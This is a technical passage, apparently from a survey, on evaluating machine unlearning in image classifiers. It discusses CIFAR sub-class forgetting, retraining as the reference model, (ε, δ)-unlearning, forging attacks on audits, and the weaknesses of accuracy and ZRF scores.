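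Negative gradient did better there because raising the loss on boys and girls also made the network worse at recognising similar classes, which it was also supposed to forget. In the model mismatch case, the damage spread in the same way and left accuracy on boys and girls at 6.78%, far below the target of 88.22%.

The two superclass cases start from the same network and the same supplied images, but negative gradient's average gap to the retrained model was 39.68 points with model mismatch and 2.43 points with data mismatch. The edited network was probably the same in both. If it scored 6.78% on boys and girls and 6.00% on all five classes of people, its accuracy on babies, men and women must have been about 5.5%. It had almost stopped recognising people, which is close to ideal when the request is to forget people but far too broad when the request is to forget only boys and girls. The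 supplied images alone are not enough to distinguish the two requests.

Fine-tuning had an average gap of only 4.58 points in the model mismatch case. This is weak evidence that the method works, because fine-tuning causes hardly any forgetting and this case requires very little.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests on CIFAR-10, which has no official superclasses, by grouping its classes into pairs, such as automobile and truck. The model retrained without automobiles still gave 87.76% of them the correct pair label. This fits the earlier finding that a network retrained without automobiles mostly mistakes them for trucks, because that mistake counts as correct when the two classes share a label. Other pairs, such as horse and ship, have much less in common, so the target would probably be lower for them.

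To handle all four cases, Zhu and colleagues propose a method called TARF. It begins with negative gradient on the supplied images and then measures how far the loss has moved on every other image:

I(x, y) = |ℓ(f_θ(x), y) − ℓ(f_θt(x), y)|

Here ℓ is the loss, θ is the original weights and θt is the weights after this first phase. If the loss on babies, men and women changes along with the loss on boys and girls, all five classes probably belong to the same concept. In the two cases with a broader target, TARF leaves these classes out of further training. It keeps training on the remaining classes while gradually weakening the negative gradient. With data mismatch, it reduced accuracy on people to 0%.

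In the target mismatch case, Zhu and colleagues assume that TARF is told how many of the remaining classes belong to the concept being forgotten. Someone who supplies photographs of boys and girls would therefore also have to say that three more classes should be forgotten.

### Forgetting too much

Several unlearning methods train on the forget images with wrong labels. He and colleagues argue that this causes problems when similar images remain in the retain set. Random labeling might assign "tree" to a photograph of a baby while thousands of photographs of other people keep the label "people". The network can fit both sets of labels only by learning the babies as exceptions. Its accuracy on the babies then drops below the retrained model's and keeps dropping as training continues, which He and colleagues call over-forgetting.

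Their alternative, NatMU, blends each forget image with images from the retain set. It takes the four labels that the original model considers most likely after the correct one, and picks a retain image for each. It then combines the two images pixel by pixel:

x = m ∘ x_f + (1 − m) ∘ x_r

In this formula, x_f is the forget image, x_r is the retain image, and m is a mask of values between 0 and 1 that sets how much each image contributes at each pixel. The blend gets the retain image's label. If a photograph of a baby is blended with one of a chimpanzee, the label "chimpanzee" is at least partly correct. The network can learn the label from the chimpanzee part of the image and ignore the baby, so it is less likely to link babies with a wrong label.

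He and colleagues tested this on rocket, sea and a third sub-class they call "Vehicle2". CIFAR-100 has no fine class of that name, only a superclass called "Vehicles 2" that contains rockets, so it is unclear which images they removed. They cannot have removed the whole superclass, because the retrained model labelled about 46% of the forgotten images correctly.

On this sub-class, they also ran the methods for 20 epochs instead of five. The competing methods' forget accuracy fell well below the target, while NatMU's stayed near it. According to He and colleagues, NatMU can reduce the gap to the retrained model on "Vehicle2" from 39.44 points to 1.72. If a method's forget accuracy keeps falling past the target, someone has to stop it at the right moment, and an owner who has no retrained model cannot tell when that is.

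A method can also match the retrained model on training images but not on new ones. On the sea sub-class, the random-labels method, Bad Teacher and SalUn came within two points of the retrained model on the training images but fell eight to ten points below it on the test images.

### Harm to the rest of the superclass

A method that forgets babies is most likely to harm the network's performance on boys, girls, men and women. The usual retain accuracy is a poor measure of this harm, because only four of the 99 remaining fine classes belong to the same superclass. If accuracy on those four fell by 25 points and nothing else changed, retain accuracy would fall by about one point.

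Some papers from 2026 therefore score the related classes separately. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) removes aquarium fish from the superclass "fish" and divides the retained classes into the four other kinds of fish (flatfish, ray, shark and trout) and the 95 unrelated classes. SalUn reduced accuracy on the aquarium fish test images to 3.0%, but accuracy on the other four kinds of fish was only 34.9%, compared with 77.8% after simple fine-tuning. On the 95 unrelated classes, SalUn scored 71.8%. A single retain accuracy for all 99 classes would have been about 70.3%, which would have barely reflected the low accuracy on the other fish.

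The same paper describes its own method as achieving "complete unlearning" because accuracy on the training images of aquarium fish fell to 0.00%. This aim differs from that of Chundawat and colleagues, and it makes sense if the owner never wants the network to label an aquarium fish "fish". If the aim is to match a network that never trained on aquarium fish, zero may be too low, because that network would still learn something about fins and tails from images of sharks and trout.

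*On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) also reports a separate accuracy for the remaining sub-classes of the same superclass. It trains a ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, and removes cockroaches from the insect superclass in Tiny ImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report a single retain accuracy. They attribute the lower retain accuracy of UNSIR and random labels to damage across the whole superclass, but a single score cannot show where the damage was.

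### What the test adds, and its limits

When the network has to forget a whole class, a method can meet the accuracy target by always pushing forget accuracy to zero. In the sub-class test, the right forget accuracy is close to zero for rockets but close to the original network's accuracy for babies. A method that always aims for zero therefore does badly on babies, and one that leaves the network unchanged does badly on rockets. A method has to do well on both kinds of sub-class to show that it adjusts to the data being forgotten rather than aiming for a fixed accuracy.

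The test is also closer to many privacy requests, in which one person's data belong to a category that many others share. Chundawat and colleagues tried this with a network that sorted smartphone sensor readings from 30 people into six activities, removing one person's readings and retraining the network. For one of the two people they tested, accuracy on that person's readings was 99.41% both before and after retraining, because the network could learn enough from the other people's movements. In such a case, forget accuracy cannot show whether the network has forgotten anything. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* arranges activity data in a similar way, with each activity as a superclass and each person as a sub-class.

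The CIFAR-20 results cover few sub-classes. Chundawat and colleagues used five, each from a different one of the 20 superclasses, and Foster and colleagues reused all five. Wang and colleagues report rocket and sea in their main results and leave other choices to an appendix. For ResNet-18, the retrained models' accuracies on the five sub-classes are all either below 25% or above 80%. Apart from the unidentified "Vehicle2" images, sub-classes that a retrained model would recognise about half the time are missing, so there is little evidence on whether methods can match a retrained model's accuracy when it falls in the middle of the range.

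The original ResNet-18 scores 93% on babies and the retrained one 82%. With only 100 test images per sub-class, that is a difference of eleven images, few enough for sampling error to matter.

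## Retraining from scratch as the reference

An unlearned network that labels 82% of baby photographs "people" counts as a success only because a network retrained without babies does the same. Nearly every judgment in these benchmarks depends on the retrained model, so it matters whether that model is a good reference.

The argument for using the retrained model as the reference is that whatever it gets right about babies, it learned from other images. Golatkar and colleagues give the example of a collection of faces, where anyone can guess, without looking at the network, that the images in the forget set show two eyes. Unlearning has to remove only what the forget set added, not that kind of knowledge.

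Forget accuracy alone cannot show whether an edit has brought a network closer to the retrained model. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which removes individual people's video clips from a network that judges how engaged someone is, warns that an edit can easily damage the predictions for those people without bringing the network any closer to the one its owner wanted. The paper's retrained model uses the same architecture, preprocessing and training procedure as the original, but is trained without the clips. Comparing it with the original also tests whether the clips were worth removing. The owner removes them because they seem harmful, and if the retrained model does no better on everyone else, perfect unlearning would not have helped either.

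### What an attacker could read out of the weights

Golatkar and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal definition. They imagine an attacker who has the network's weights w and computes something from them with a "readout function" f. The result could be the accuracy on airplanes, the representation of one photograph or the verdict of a membership attack. Unlearning changes the weights from w to S(w), and S is optimal for the readout f if

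KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) = 0

On the left, someone trains a network on all the data, unlearns the forget set and computes f. On the right, someone trains on the retain set alone, applies another function S₀ and computes f. Training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so f varies from run to run and each side is a probability distribution. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

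KL(p ‖ q) = E_{x∼p}[log(p(x) / q(x))]

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In words, every possible result of the readout must be exactly as likely as it would be if the forget set had never existed. An attacker who sees the result can then only guess whether the network once trained on the forget set.

In the simplest case, S₀ does nothing and the right-hand side is plain retraining. Golatkar and colleagues allow other choices because their own method adds noise to the weights, so a retrained model with similar noise is a fairer comparison. S₀ must not depend on the forget set. If it did, it could discard the retrained weights and train a new network on all the data, and the two sides would then match even if S had changed nothing.

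A method could also satisfy the definition by replacing every weight with a fixed constant, which would make the two distributions identical but the network useless. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of two terms, the loss on the retain set and λ times the divergence, where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for better forgetting.

A method can pass for one readout and fail for another. The network with the deleted airplane row, for example, matches a retrained one in forget accuracy but not in its representations. Golatkar and colleagues prove that the divergence for any readout is at most the divergence between the two distributions of weights:

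KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | D_r) ) ≤ KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | D_r) )

If the weights of the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, the results of any test computed from those weights will too, including tests that nobody has invented yet. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and estimating a distribution over that many numbers would take far too many training runs to be practical.

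Their way around this is to compare pairs of runs that share a random seed. Suppose a method first edits the weights to h(w) and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. If w′ stands for the retrained weights from the same seed, and they get noise of the same kind, the divergence is at most

½ E[ (h(w) − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(w) − w′) ]

where the average runs over seeds. A method can lower this bound by moving the weights closer to the retrained ones or by adding more noise in the directions where they differ. The approach assumes that the forget set is a small part of the data and that leaving it out changes training only slightly. That is easier to believe for a CIFAR-100 class, at 1% of the images, than for a CIFAR-10 class at 10%.

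### Allowing a small difference

Exact equality is too much to ask of an approximate method. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a looser definition from earlier work by Neel and others, which borrows its form from differential privacy. With θ_r for the retrained and θ_u for the unlearned weights, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible weights,

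Pr[θ_r ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ_u ∈ R] + δ

Pr[θ_u ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[θ_r ∈ R] + δ

For example, R could be the set of all networks that label at least 83% of baby images "people". Suppose 40% of retraining runs produce such a network. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, between about 36% and 44% of unlearning runs must also produce one. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small absolute difference on top of that. With δ = 0.01, an outcome that retraining never produces may turn up in up to 1% of unlearning runs.

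When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions have to be identical. Retraining from scratch meets that standard by construction, according to *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026), a theoretical study of simpler models. The main drawback it lists is that the owner has to store the full dataset.

The inequalities must hold for every dataset, every forget set and every R, so they are a guarantee about a method rather than a measurement of one network. A benchmark that compares forget accuracy, retain accuracy and an attack score, usually on a handful of networks, can show that a method violates the definition but not that it satisfies it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, settles for a definition of class unlearning that is easier to test, based on the observed behaviour of retrained models. That behaviour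 includes the probabilities they give to the remaining classes, which forget accuracy does not measure.

### The reference depends on the training recipe

Both definitions compare distributions, so "the retrained model" in a results table is one draw from many possible networks, or the average of a few. Yong and colleagues therefore use a population of retrained models, but training more networks does not help if the training recipe shifts all of them.

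Foster and colleagues removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100 and retrained a ResNet-18. The retrained model's retain accuracy, apparently on test images, was 72.83%, compared with 76.27% for the original. Leaving out 1% of the images should hardly lower accuracy, and choosing among 99 classes is if anything slightly easier than choosing among 100. Removing mushrooms instead caused almost the same drop. When they retrained a Vision Transformer without rockets, however, retain accuracy rose from 88.88% to 90.07%. Muizz and colleagues also retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and their retain accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

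The missing rockets therefore probably did not cause the 3.4-point drop. Chance variation in the retraining runs probably did not cause it either, since their reported spread is only 0.42 points. The original model has a reported spread of zero, which suggests that it was a single network, and it may have scored unusually high by chance. Early stopping could also have contributed, because it can end two training runs at different stages.

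Whatever the cause, the drop changes which methods look good. The table compares the retain accuracies that Foster and colleagues report with both possible targets:

| Method | Retain accuracy | Distance from the retrained model | Distance from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 73.34% | 0.51 | 2.93 |
| UNSIR | 73.89% | 1.06 | 2.38 |
| Bad Teacher | 74.53% | 1.70 | 1.74 |
| SSD | 74.54% | 1.71 | 1.73 |
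| Fine-tuning | 64.05% | 8.78 | 12.22 |

The random labels method ranks first and SSD fourth when methods are ranked by closeness to the retrained model. Ranking them by closeness to the original model exactly reverses the order of these top four, although SSD and Bad Teacher are practically tied. A method that removed the rockets and left everything else untouched would be 3.44 points away from the retrained model and would rank below all the other methods except fine-tuning. If a paper's retrained model is noticeably worse than its original model on the retained classes, ranking methods by closeness to the retrained model partly rewards them for doing worse on those classes too.

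Retraining with the same recipe as the original model still leaves open how long to train. Removing the airplane class from CIFAR-10 shrinks an epoch from 50,000 images to 45,000. The researcher can keep the number of epochs and make 10% fewer weight updates, or keep the number of updates and show the network each remaining image more often. Either choice is defensible, and papers rarely discuss it.

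### When training does not start from scratch

The argument for the reference assumes that the retrained model learned everything from the retain set. That is false if the model starts from pretrained weights. Chundawat and colleagues used pretrained weights for their CIFAR-20 networks and for their CIFAR-100 networks in whole-class forgetting, but not for their CIFAR-10 networks. ImageNet, the usual source of such weights, includes mushrooms and table lamps among its 1,000 classes.

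Pretraining probably has only a modest effect on forget accuracy, because it can teach a network what mushrooms look like but not which of the 20 CIFAR labels they belong under. The retrained ResNet-18 labelled only 4% of mushrooms "fruit and vegetables", so it had not learned to give them that label.

The effect on what the network contains could be much larger. A pretrained network may already produce similar representations for all mushrooms before it trains on CIFAR, and retraining without mushrooms need not undo this. A test of the network's internal representations, or of how quickly it relearns mushrooms, would then find traces of the class in the reference itself. An unlearned model with the same traces would pass without having forgotten mushrooms, though it might have forgotten the CIFAR photographs of them.

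### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises the more basic objection that nobody can prove from a network's weights that it has unlearned an image, because training with and without that image can lead to the same weights.

Each update in training uses the average gradient over a minibatch, a small random group of images. Suppose an owner has logged every minibatch and the weights after each update, and then has to remove one image, x*. For each minibatch that contains x*, the owner looks for one without it that would have produced almost the same update. After replacing them all, the owner has a plausible record of a training run that never used x* and ended in exactly the weights the network already had. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They argue that, by a definition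 based on weights alone, the network has now unlearned x*, although nothing in it has changed.

Larger minibatches make forging easier. If the update from a single image has mean μ and total variance σ², the average over b independently drawn images has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a minibatch update differs from μ by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²). When b is large, nearly all minibatch updates are close to μ and therefore to one another.

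Thudi and colleagues tried this with LeNet-5, a small network, on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. For each update to be forged, they drew many random minibatches that left out x* and kept the one whose result came closest to the recorded weights. With 1,000 images per minibatch, the remaining difference was about one in a million. It stayed below one in ten thousand even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. They conclude that an owner can only claim to have run a particular unlearning algorithm, and that the claim needs an outside audit.

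In the later paper *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) dispute how easily a forger could escape detection. They study the set of data points whose gradient is within ε of a given gradient, and prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If d − r were 100, halving ε would shrink the bound by a factor of 2⁵⁰. A forger who needs a very close match would therefore have to construct unusual data, which statistical tests on the minibatches could detect.

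This is consistent with the MNIST experiment, where ordinary digits were enough for a loose match. The disagreement is about how small a mismatch an auditor can insist on. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware. Dixit and colleagues cite work by Suliman and others in which forged minibatches typically caused larger errors than this harmless variation, so an auditor may be able to tell them apart. *zkUnlearner* (2025) responds to the call for audits with cryptographic proofs that the owner carried out the unlearning, and adds defences against two known forging attacks.

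Forging looks much harder for whole classes than for single images. The proof by Thudi and colleagues assumes that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution, but removing all the deer from a dataset changes its distribution. Also, only images of deer can raise the weights in the "deer" row of a ResNet-18's final layer, so under plain gradient descent no minibatch without deer can reproduce an update that raised them. Dixit and colleagues likewise expect that removing a whole class could easily lead to a very different network.

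Forgeability also does little to weaken the retrained model as a benchmark reference. The researcher who trains it knows which images went in and does not have to prove it. The (ε, δ) definition also fixes the training algorithm, including its random sampling of minibatches, so a sequence chosen by hand to match an old log is not a run of that algorithm. The objection does apply when someone treats a good benchmark score as evidence that a company has deleted a person's data.

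### Removing examples or removing a concept

Triantafillou and colleagues accept retraining as a reference but argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals. They call the first goal "untraining", which means removing the influence of the specific examples in the forget set. They want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, even if the forget set contains only some examples of it.

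One paper distinguishes untraining from unlearning by the retrained network each aims to match. Here D is the training set, A is the training algorithm, S is the forget set, and S_full is all the training examples of the concept. Untraining aims for A(D \ S), a network trained on everything except the forget set. Unlearning aims for A(D \ S_full), a network trained without any example of the concept. The usual reference, retrained on everything outside the forget set, therefore defines only untraining.

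The difference between untraining and unlearning shows up in a dataset of shapes where the forget set is one star and two circles. A network perfectly untrained on the forget set still recognises circles, because many others remain in the data, but gets the star wrong. A network that has unlearned "being a circle or a star" gets both wrong. This difference matters in practice, because in tests on corrupted training data, methods designed for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only part of the corruption.

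The distinction gives three cases for babies in CIFAR-20. The percentages are shares of baby photographs labelled "people", taken from Chundawat and colleagues' ResNet-18 results where these exist. The 0% comes from Zhu and colleagues' finding for a network trained without people.

| Images supplied | Concept to remove | Target of untraining | Target of unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 babies | Baby | 82% | 82% |
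| 50 of the 500 babies | Baby | Probably close to the original 93% | 82% |
| All 500 babies | People | 82% | 0% |

The top row is the standard sub-class test. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the two goals coincide when the forget set includes every instance. They also coincide in ordinary class forgetting. The criticism by Triantafillou and colleagues applies to the other two rows. The bottom row shows the kind of mismatch that Zhu and colleagues tested with boys and girls.

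Under both definitions, a network can forget babies and still recognise 82% of them as people, because it can use what it learns from boys, girls, men and women. Someone who objects that such a network has not forgotten babies wants it to stop giving a certain answer, regardless of what it can learn from the rest of the data.

A defender of the reference can reply that this aim is legitimate but different, and should have its own name and test. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue this in *Position*, a paper on the use of the word "unlearning" for language models. They hold that retraining remains the right definition even where it is impractical, and that a researcher without a retrained model should justify a substitute or describe the goal as something else, such as keeping the model from disclosing certain content. If the concept is wider than the forget set, the defender can remove more images,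 retrain again and still have a definite target.

The weak point of this reply is that someone has to decide which images belong to the concept, and the supplied photographs are not enough to determine that. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that a general ability such as detecting edges may come from so many kinds of images that there is no natural subset to remove. CIFAR avoids most of this difficulty because its labels define the concepts in advance. For the benchmarks described here, the defenders have the stronger argument, provided that researchers state which concept they intend to remove.

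### Scoring without a retrained model

Outside a benchmark, the owner usually has no retrained model to compare with. Chundawat and colleagues designed the zero retrain forgetting score, or ZRF, for this situation. It compares the unlearned model M with a randomly initialised network T, which has learned nothing:

ZRF = 1 − (1/n_f) Σ JS( M(x_i), T(x_i) )

The sum runs over the n_f images in the forget set, and M(x_i) and T(x_i) are the two networks' output probabilities. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL:

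JS(M, T) = ½ KL(M ‖ m) + ½ KL(T ‖ m), where m = (M + T)/2

Chundawat and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which is correct if the logarithms are base 2. A score near 1 means the model's answers on the forget set look random, and a low score means they follow a definite pattern. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. For example, if T gives each of 20 classes a probability of 5%, a model that is completely certain of one class for every image scores about 0.15, whether or not that class is correct.

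Neither extreme is the goal. In the example of the forgotten Boeings, Chundawat and colleagues say that a model scores near 0 if it almost always calls them some unrelated thing, and 1 if it gives every class the same probability. They want neither. The ideal, in their view, is the score of a model trained without the forget set, and it varies with the network, the dataset and the forget set. These are their scores for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-20:

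| Forgotten sub-class | Original model | Retrained model | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mushroom | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Lamp | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Baby | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Sea | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The paper treats the rise from 0.87 to 0.99 for rockets as a sign of effective forgetting, but 0.99 is too high by its own account of the ideal score. For babies, Bad Teacher's score is 0.11 away from the retrained model's, while the score of the original model, which has forgotten nothing, is 0.03 away. Lamp is the only sub-class for which Bad Teacher comes closer than the original. Treating a higher score as better also gives Bad Teacher an unfair advantage, because the method trains the model to imitate a random network on the forget images, and the score measures that imitation.

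The original models' scores are also surprisingly high. These models labelled between 77% and 97% of the images correctly, and a reasonably confident network should score well below 0.84 by the formula. The published figures may use a different scaling, so it is safer to compare them with one another than with the stated range.

Without a retrained model the ideal ZRF score is unknown, so Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the original model's score on a test set as the reference, since the model has never trained on those images. That makes sense for forgetting randomly chosen photographs, but less so for forgetting a class or sub-class. The original model has never trained on the test photographs of babies, but it has learned about babies from 500 others. Its score on the test photographs therefore reflects how a network responds to new pictures of a familiar subject, while the benchmark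 requires a reference for how it responds to an unfamiliar one.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use unseen images to guide the unlearning itself. Their method, ReGUn, sets aside some labelled images before training. For each batch of forget images B_f, it draws a batch of these held-out images, B_h, with the same number from each class. It then averages the original model's output probabilities over them:

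q(B_f) = (1/|B_h|) Σ p(· | x), summed over the images x in B_h

Training pushes the output for every image in B_f towards q, while ordinary training on retain images preserves performance on the rest. The forget set still influences the original model, but ReGUn uses only that model's outputs on images it has never trained on. Mirlach and colleagues expected these outputs to be close enough to a retrained model's, and their test with randomly chosen forget images supported this.

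Using ReGUn to remove a random 10% of the training pool from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on the forgotten training images from 100% to 96.7%, while a retrained model scored 94.3%. Of the methods compared, ReGUn had the smallest average gap from the retrained model when the forget set was 1% or 50% of the pool, and the second smallest at 10%. ReGUn has no formal guarantee, and measuring the gaps still required retraining networks.

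ReGUn's main experiments concern individual images, and the method would need changes to forget whole classes. If every image in B_f is a deer, B_h consists of unseen deer, most of which the original model labels correctly. Training towards the target q would then keep the network answering "deer", which a retrained model would never do. With sub-classes, the result would depend on which one is being forgotten. ReGUn matches images by the labels the network uses, so for babies it would draw held-out images of people, and q would be mostly "people", close to the retrained model, which gives that label to 82% of babies. For rockets it would draw held-out vehicles, and q would be mostly the vehicle label, which the retrained ResNet-18 of Chundawat and colleagues gave to only 3% of rockets.

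## Scoring by accuracy, and what it misses

Most papers compare the unlearned model with its reference by counting correct labels, and Gao and colleagues describe accuracy-based scores as the most widely used kind. These scores take little computation, but two networks can have the same accuracy and still differ greatly internally. When the accuracies differ, the ranking of methods depends on how a paper combines those accuracies.

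### The formulas

For a network with weights θ and a set S of labelled images, accuracy is

Acc(θ, S) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[ argmax_k f_k(x) = y ]

The sum runs over the images x in S, y is the correct label of x, and f_k(x) is the network's score for class k. The bracketed term equals 1 if the correct class has the highest score and 0 otherwise. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, apply this formula to four sets of images:

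- forget accuracy, on the forget set D_f
- retain accuracy, on the retain set D_r
- test forget accuracy, on test images of the forgotten classes
- test retain accuracy, on test images of the remaining classes

Many papers also report a plain "test accuracy" without saying whether the test set still includes the forgotten class. If that class makes up a share s of the full test set, then

full test accuracy = (1 − s) × test retain accuracy + s × test forget accuracy

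On CIFAR-10, s is 0.1, so a network that never recognises the forgotten class cannot score above 90% on the full test set. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) reports a test accuracy of 95.64% for a ResNet-18 retrained without one class, so the test set used must have excluded that class.

The average gap combines several scores into one. If m_1 to m_n are the chosen scores,

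average gap = (1/n) Σ | m_i(θ_u) − m_i(θ_r) |

Different papers average different scores. *Remaining-Data-Free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) averages forget, retain and test accuracy. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) adds the result of a membership inference attack.

An average like this can make a complete failure look moderate. In Cheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, the original model labelled 79.69% of the forgotten class correctly and the retrained model none of it, yet the original's average gap was only 26.84 points. Including test accuracy adds almost no information, because it can be calculated almost exactly from accuracy on the remaining and forgotten classes. For the retrained model, the formula above gives 0.99 × 76.52% + 0.01 × 0% = 75.75%, and the published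 figure is 75.76%. The average therefore counts accuracy on the remaining classes almost twice and forget accuracy only once.

Kim and colleagues' score, AGL, multiplies (1 − gap) over the four accuracies instead of averaging the gaps, so a perfect match scores 1. When every gap is small, the product is close to 1 minus the sum of the gaps and ranks methods much as the average does. A single large gap, however, brings the product much closer to zero. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to make it forget one CIFAR-10 class, but it still labelled 91.64% of the forget set correctly. Its average gap was only 37.84 points because its retain and test accuracies were within half a point of the retrained model's. Multiplying the same four scores would give about 0.03 out of 1.

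### Lowest score or closest score

Some papers rank methods by the lowest forget accuracy, provided retain accuracy stays high. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025), for example, treats zero as the ideal and describes a method that reaches it as having forgotten the class completely. Other papers rank by the smallest gap to the retrained model.

*Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) combines the two rules in one definition. It calls for the lowest possible forget accuracy, ideally the level of a model that never trained on the data, and equates that level with random guessing or with the model's normal accuracy on unseen images. No method can aim for all three targets on the sea sub-class in CIFAR-20, where the lowest possible accuracy is 0%, random guessing gives 5%, and a ResNet-18 that Foster and colleagues retrained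 without sea images scored 91.47%.

When the request covers a whole class, the retrained model's forget accuracy is zero and the two rules agree on the target. A method can also reach this target most easily here without removing anything from the network's inner layers.

### Deleting one row gets a near-perfect score

The "hiding" baseline of Golatkar and colleagues does this by deleting the forgotten class's output row. The table gives their error rates for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class on a small convolutional network. The last column is the average gap in points, which is calculated from the three published errors and does not appear in their paper.

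| Network | Error on forget set | Error on retain set | Error on test set | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100% | 0% | 21.1% | 0 |
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 14.4% | 35.6 |
| Hiding | 100% | 0% | 21.0% | 0.03 |
| Negative gradient | 100% | 0% | 20.2% | 0.3 |
| Variational forgetting | 100% | 2.3% | 22.8% | 1.3 |
| Fisher forgetting | 100% | 2.6% | 23.7% | 1.7 |
| Random labels | 88.1% | 0% | 20.7% | 4.1 |
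| Fine-tuning | 10.0% | 0% | 14.3% | 32.3 |

Hiding ranks first by a wide margin. The paper's own methods, Fisher and variational forgetting, rank behind it because they add noise, which somewhat reduces accuracy on the other classes.

Forgetting the class requires most of the rise in test error from 14.4% to about 21%. The test set still contains 1,000 images of that class among its 10,000, so a network that never labels them correctly has an error of at least 10%. Of the retrained model's 2,110 errors, 1,000 are on the forgotten class and 1,110 are on the other 9,000 images, which gives an error rate of 12.3% on the remaining classes. The same calculation gives 12.2% for hiding. The total error rises by less than ten points because the original model already mislabelled some images of the forgotten class, and because some of its other mistakes disappear when that label is no longer available.

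Hiding does so well because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. With the forgotten class's row gone, no image of that class can get its correct label, so forget accuracy must be zero. Retain accuracy cannot fall, because any image from another class that the original model labelled correctly already had its highest score on the correct class, and removing a different class's score cannot change that. The original model made no errors on the retain set, so the 100% and the 0% in the table were certain before the experiment. Only the close match on test images is an empirical result, and it is unsurprising because both networks learned to tell the same nine classes apart from the same photographs.

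Golatkar and colleagues needed other tests to tell hiding from retraining, such as how quickly the network relearns the class.

### One number instead of one row

An even smaller edit works too. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, leave the row in place and subtract a constant β from the class's bias, the fixed amount that the final layer adds to its score for every image:

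b_c ← b_c − β

They call this BiasShift. If β is large enough, the forgotten class never has the highest score, and an image that the network labelled correctly as something else keeps its label. Their results for ResNet-18 were:

| Dataset and classes forgotten | β | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 15 | 93.20% | 0% | 95.53% | 96.14% |
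| CIFAR-10, 3 classes | 15 | 92.70% | 0% | 96.20% | 97.21% |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 25 | 76.00% | 0% | 76.49% | 76.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 3 classes | 20 | 77.41% | 0% | 76.00% | 77.73% |

Zheng and colleagues offer BiasShift as a warning about the scores, not as a way to protect data. They add that someone who can read the final layer after BiasShift will notice one bias far below the rest and can infer which class the owner removed.

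A low bias for the forgotten class is weaker evidence of a trick than it sounds, because it is normal for a network that never trained on the class. The training gradient that lowers a missing class's score also lowers its bias. In Zheng and colleagues' own comparison on CIFAR-10, retraining from scratch also left the forgotten classes with much lower biases than the others. They propose new scores that penalise a method when the forgotten class's bias falls far below the others, but these scores could favour a network that is less like the retrained one.

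### Near ties among real methods

Methods that change only the final layer can score nearly as well as those that change the whole network. Jeon and colleagues built one called head distillation. They froze every layer of a ResNet-18 except the last and trained that layer to imitate the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. This took 6.2 seconds, and forget accuracy fell to zero, as it did for the five published methods they compared it with. Kim and colleagues used existing methods to forget 100 classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million larger photographs. They applied each method to the whole network and then to the final layer alone, and found little difference in the AGL score.

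On CIFAR-10, the methods' scores often differ too little to rank them. In a larger comparison, Jeon and colleagues tested 12 methods for removing one class. All 12 had forget accuracy below 2% and accuracy above 99% on the retained training images. The average gaps, calculated from the published forget, retain and test accuracies, range from 0.03 to 1.16 points. Random labels has the smallest gap, followed by SalUn. Yet those two were among the three methods that removed the least information about the class from the inner layers, by the paper's measure.

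Ding and colleagues report average gaps of 0.50 points for SalUn and 0.42 for their own method on the same kind of task. Their method was slightly closer to the retrained model on the forget and retain sets and slightly further from it on the test set. Over five runs, the test accuracies of the two methods had standard deviations of 0.44 and 0.30 points, so the 0.08-point difference between their average gaps is not a reason to prefer either method.

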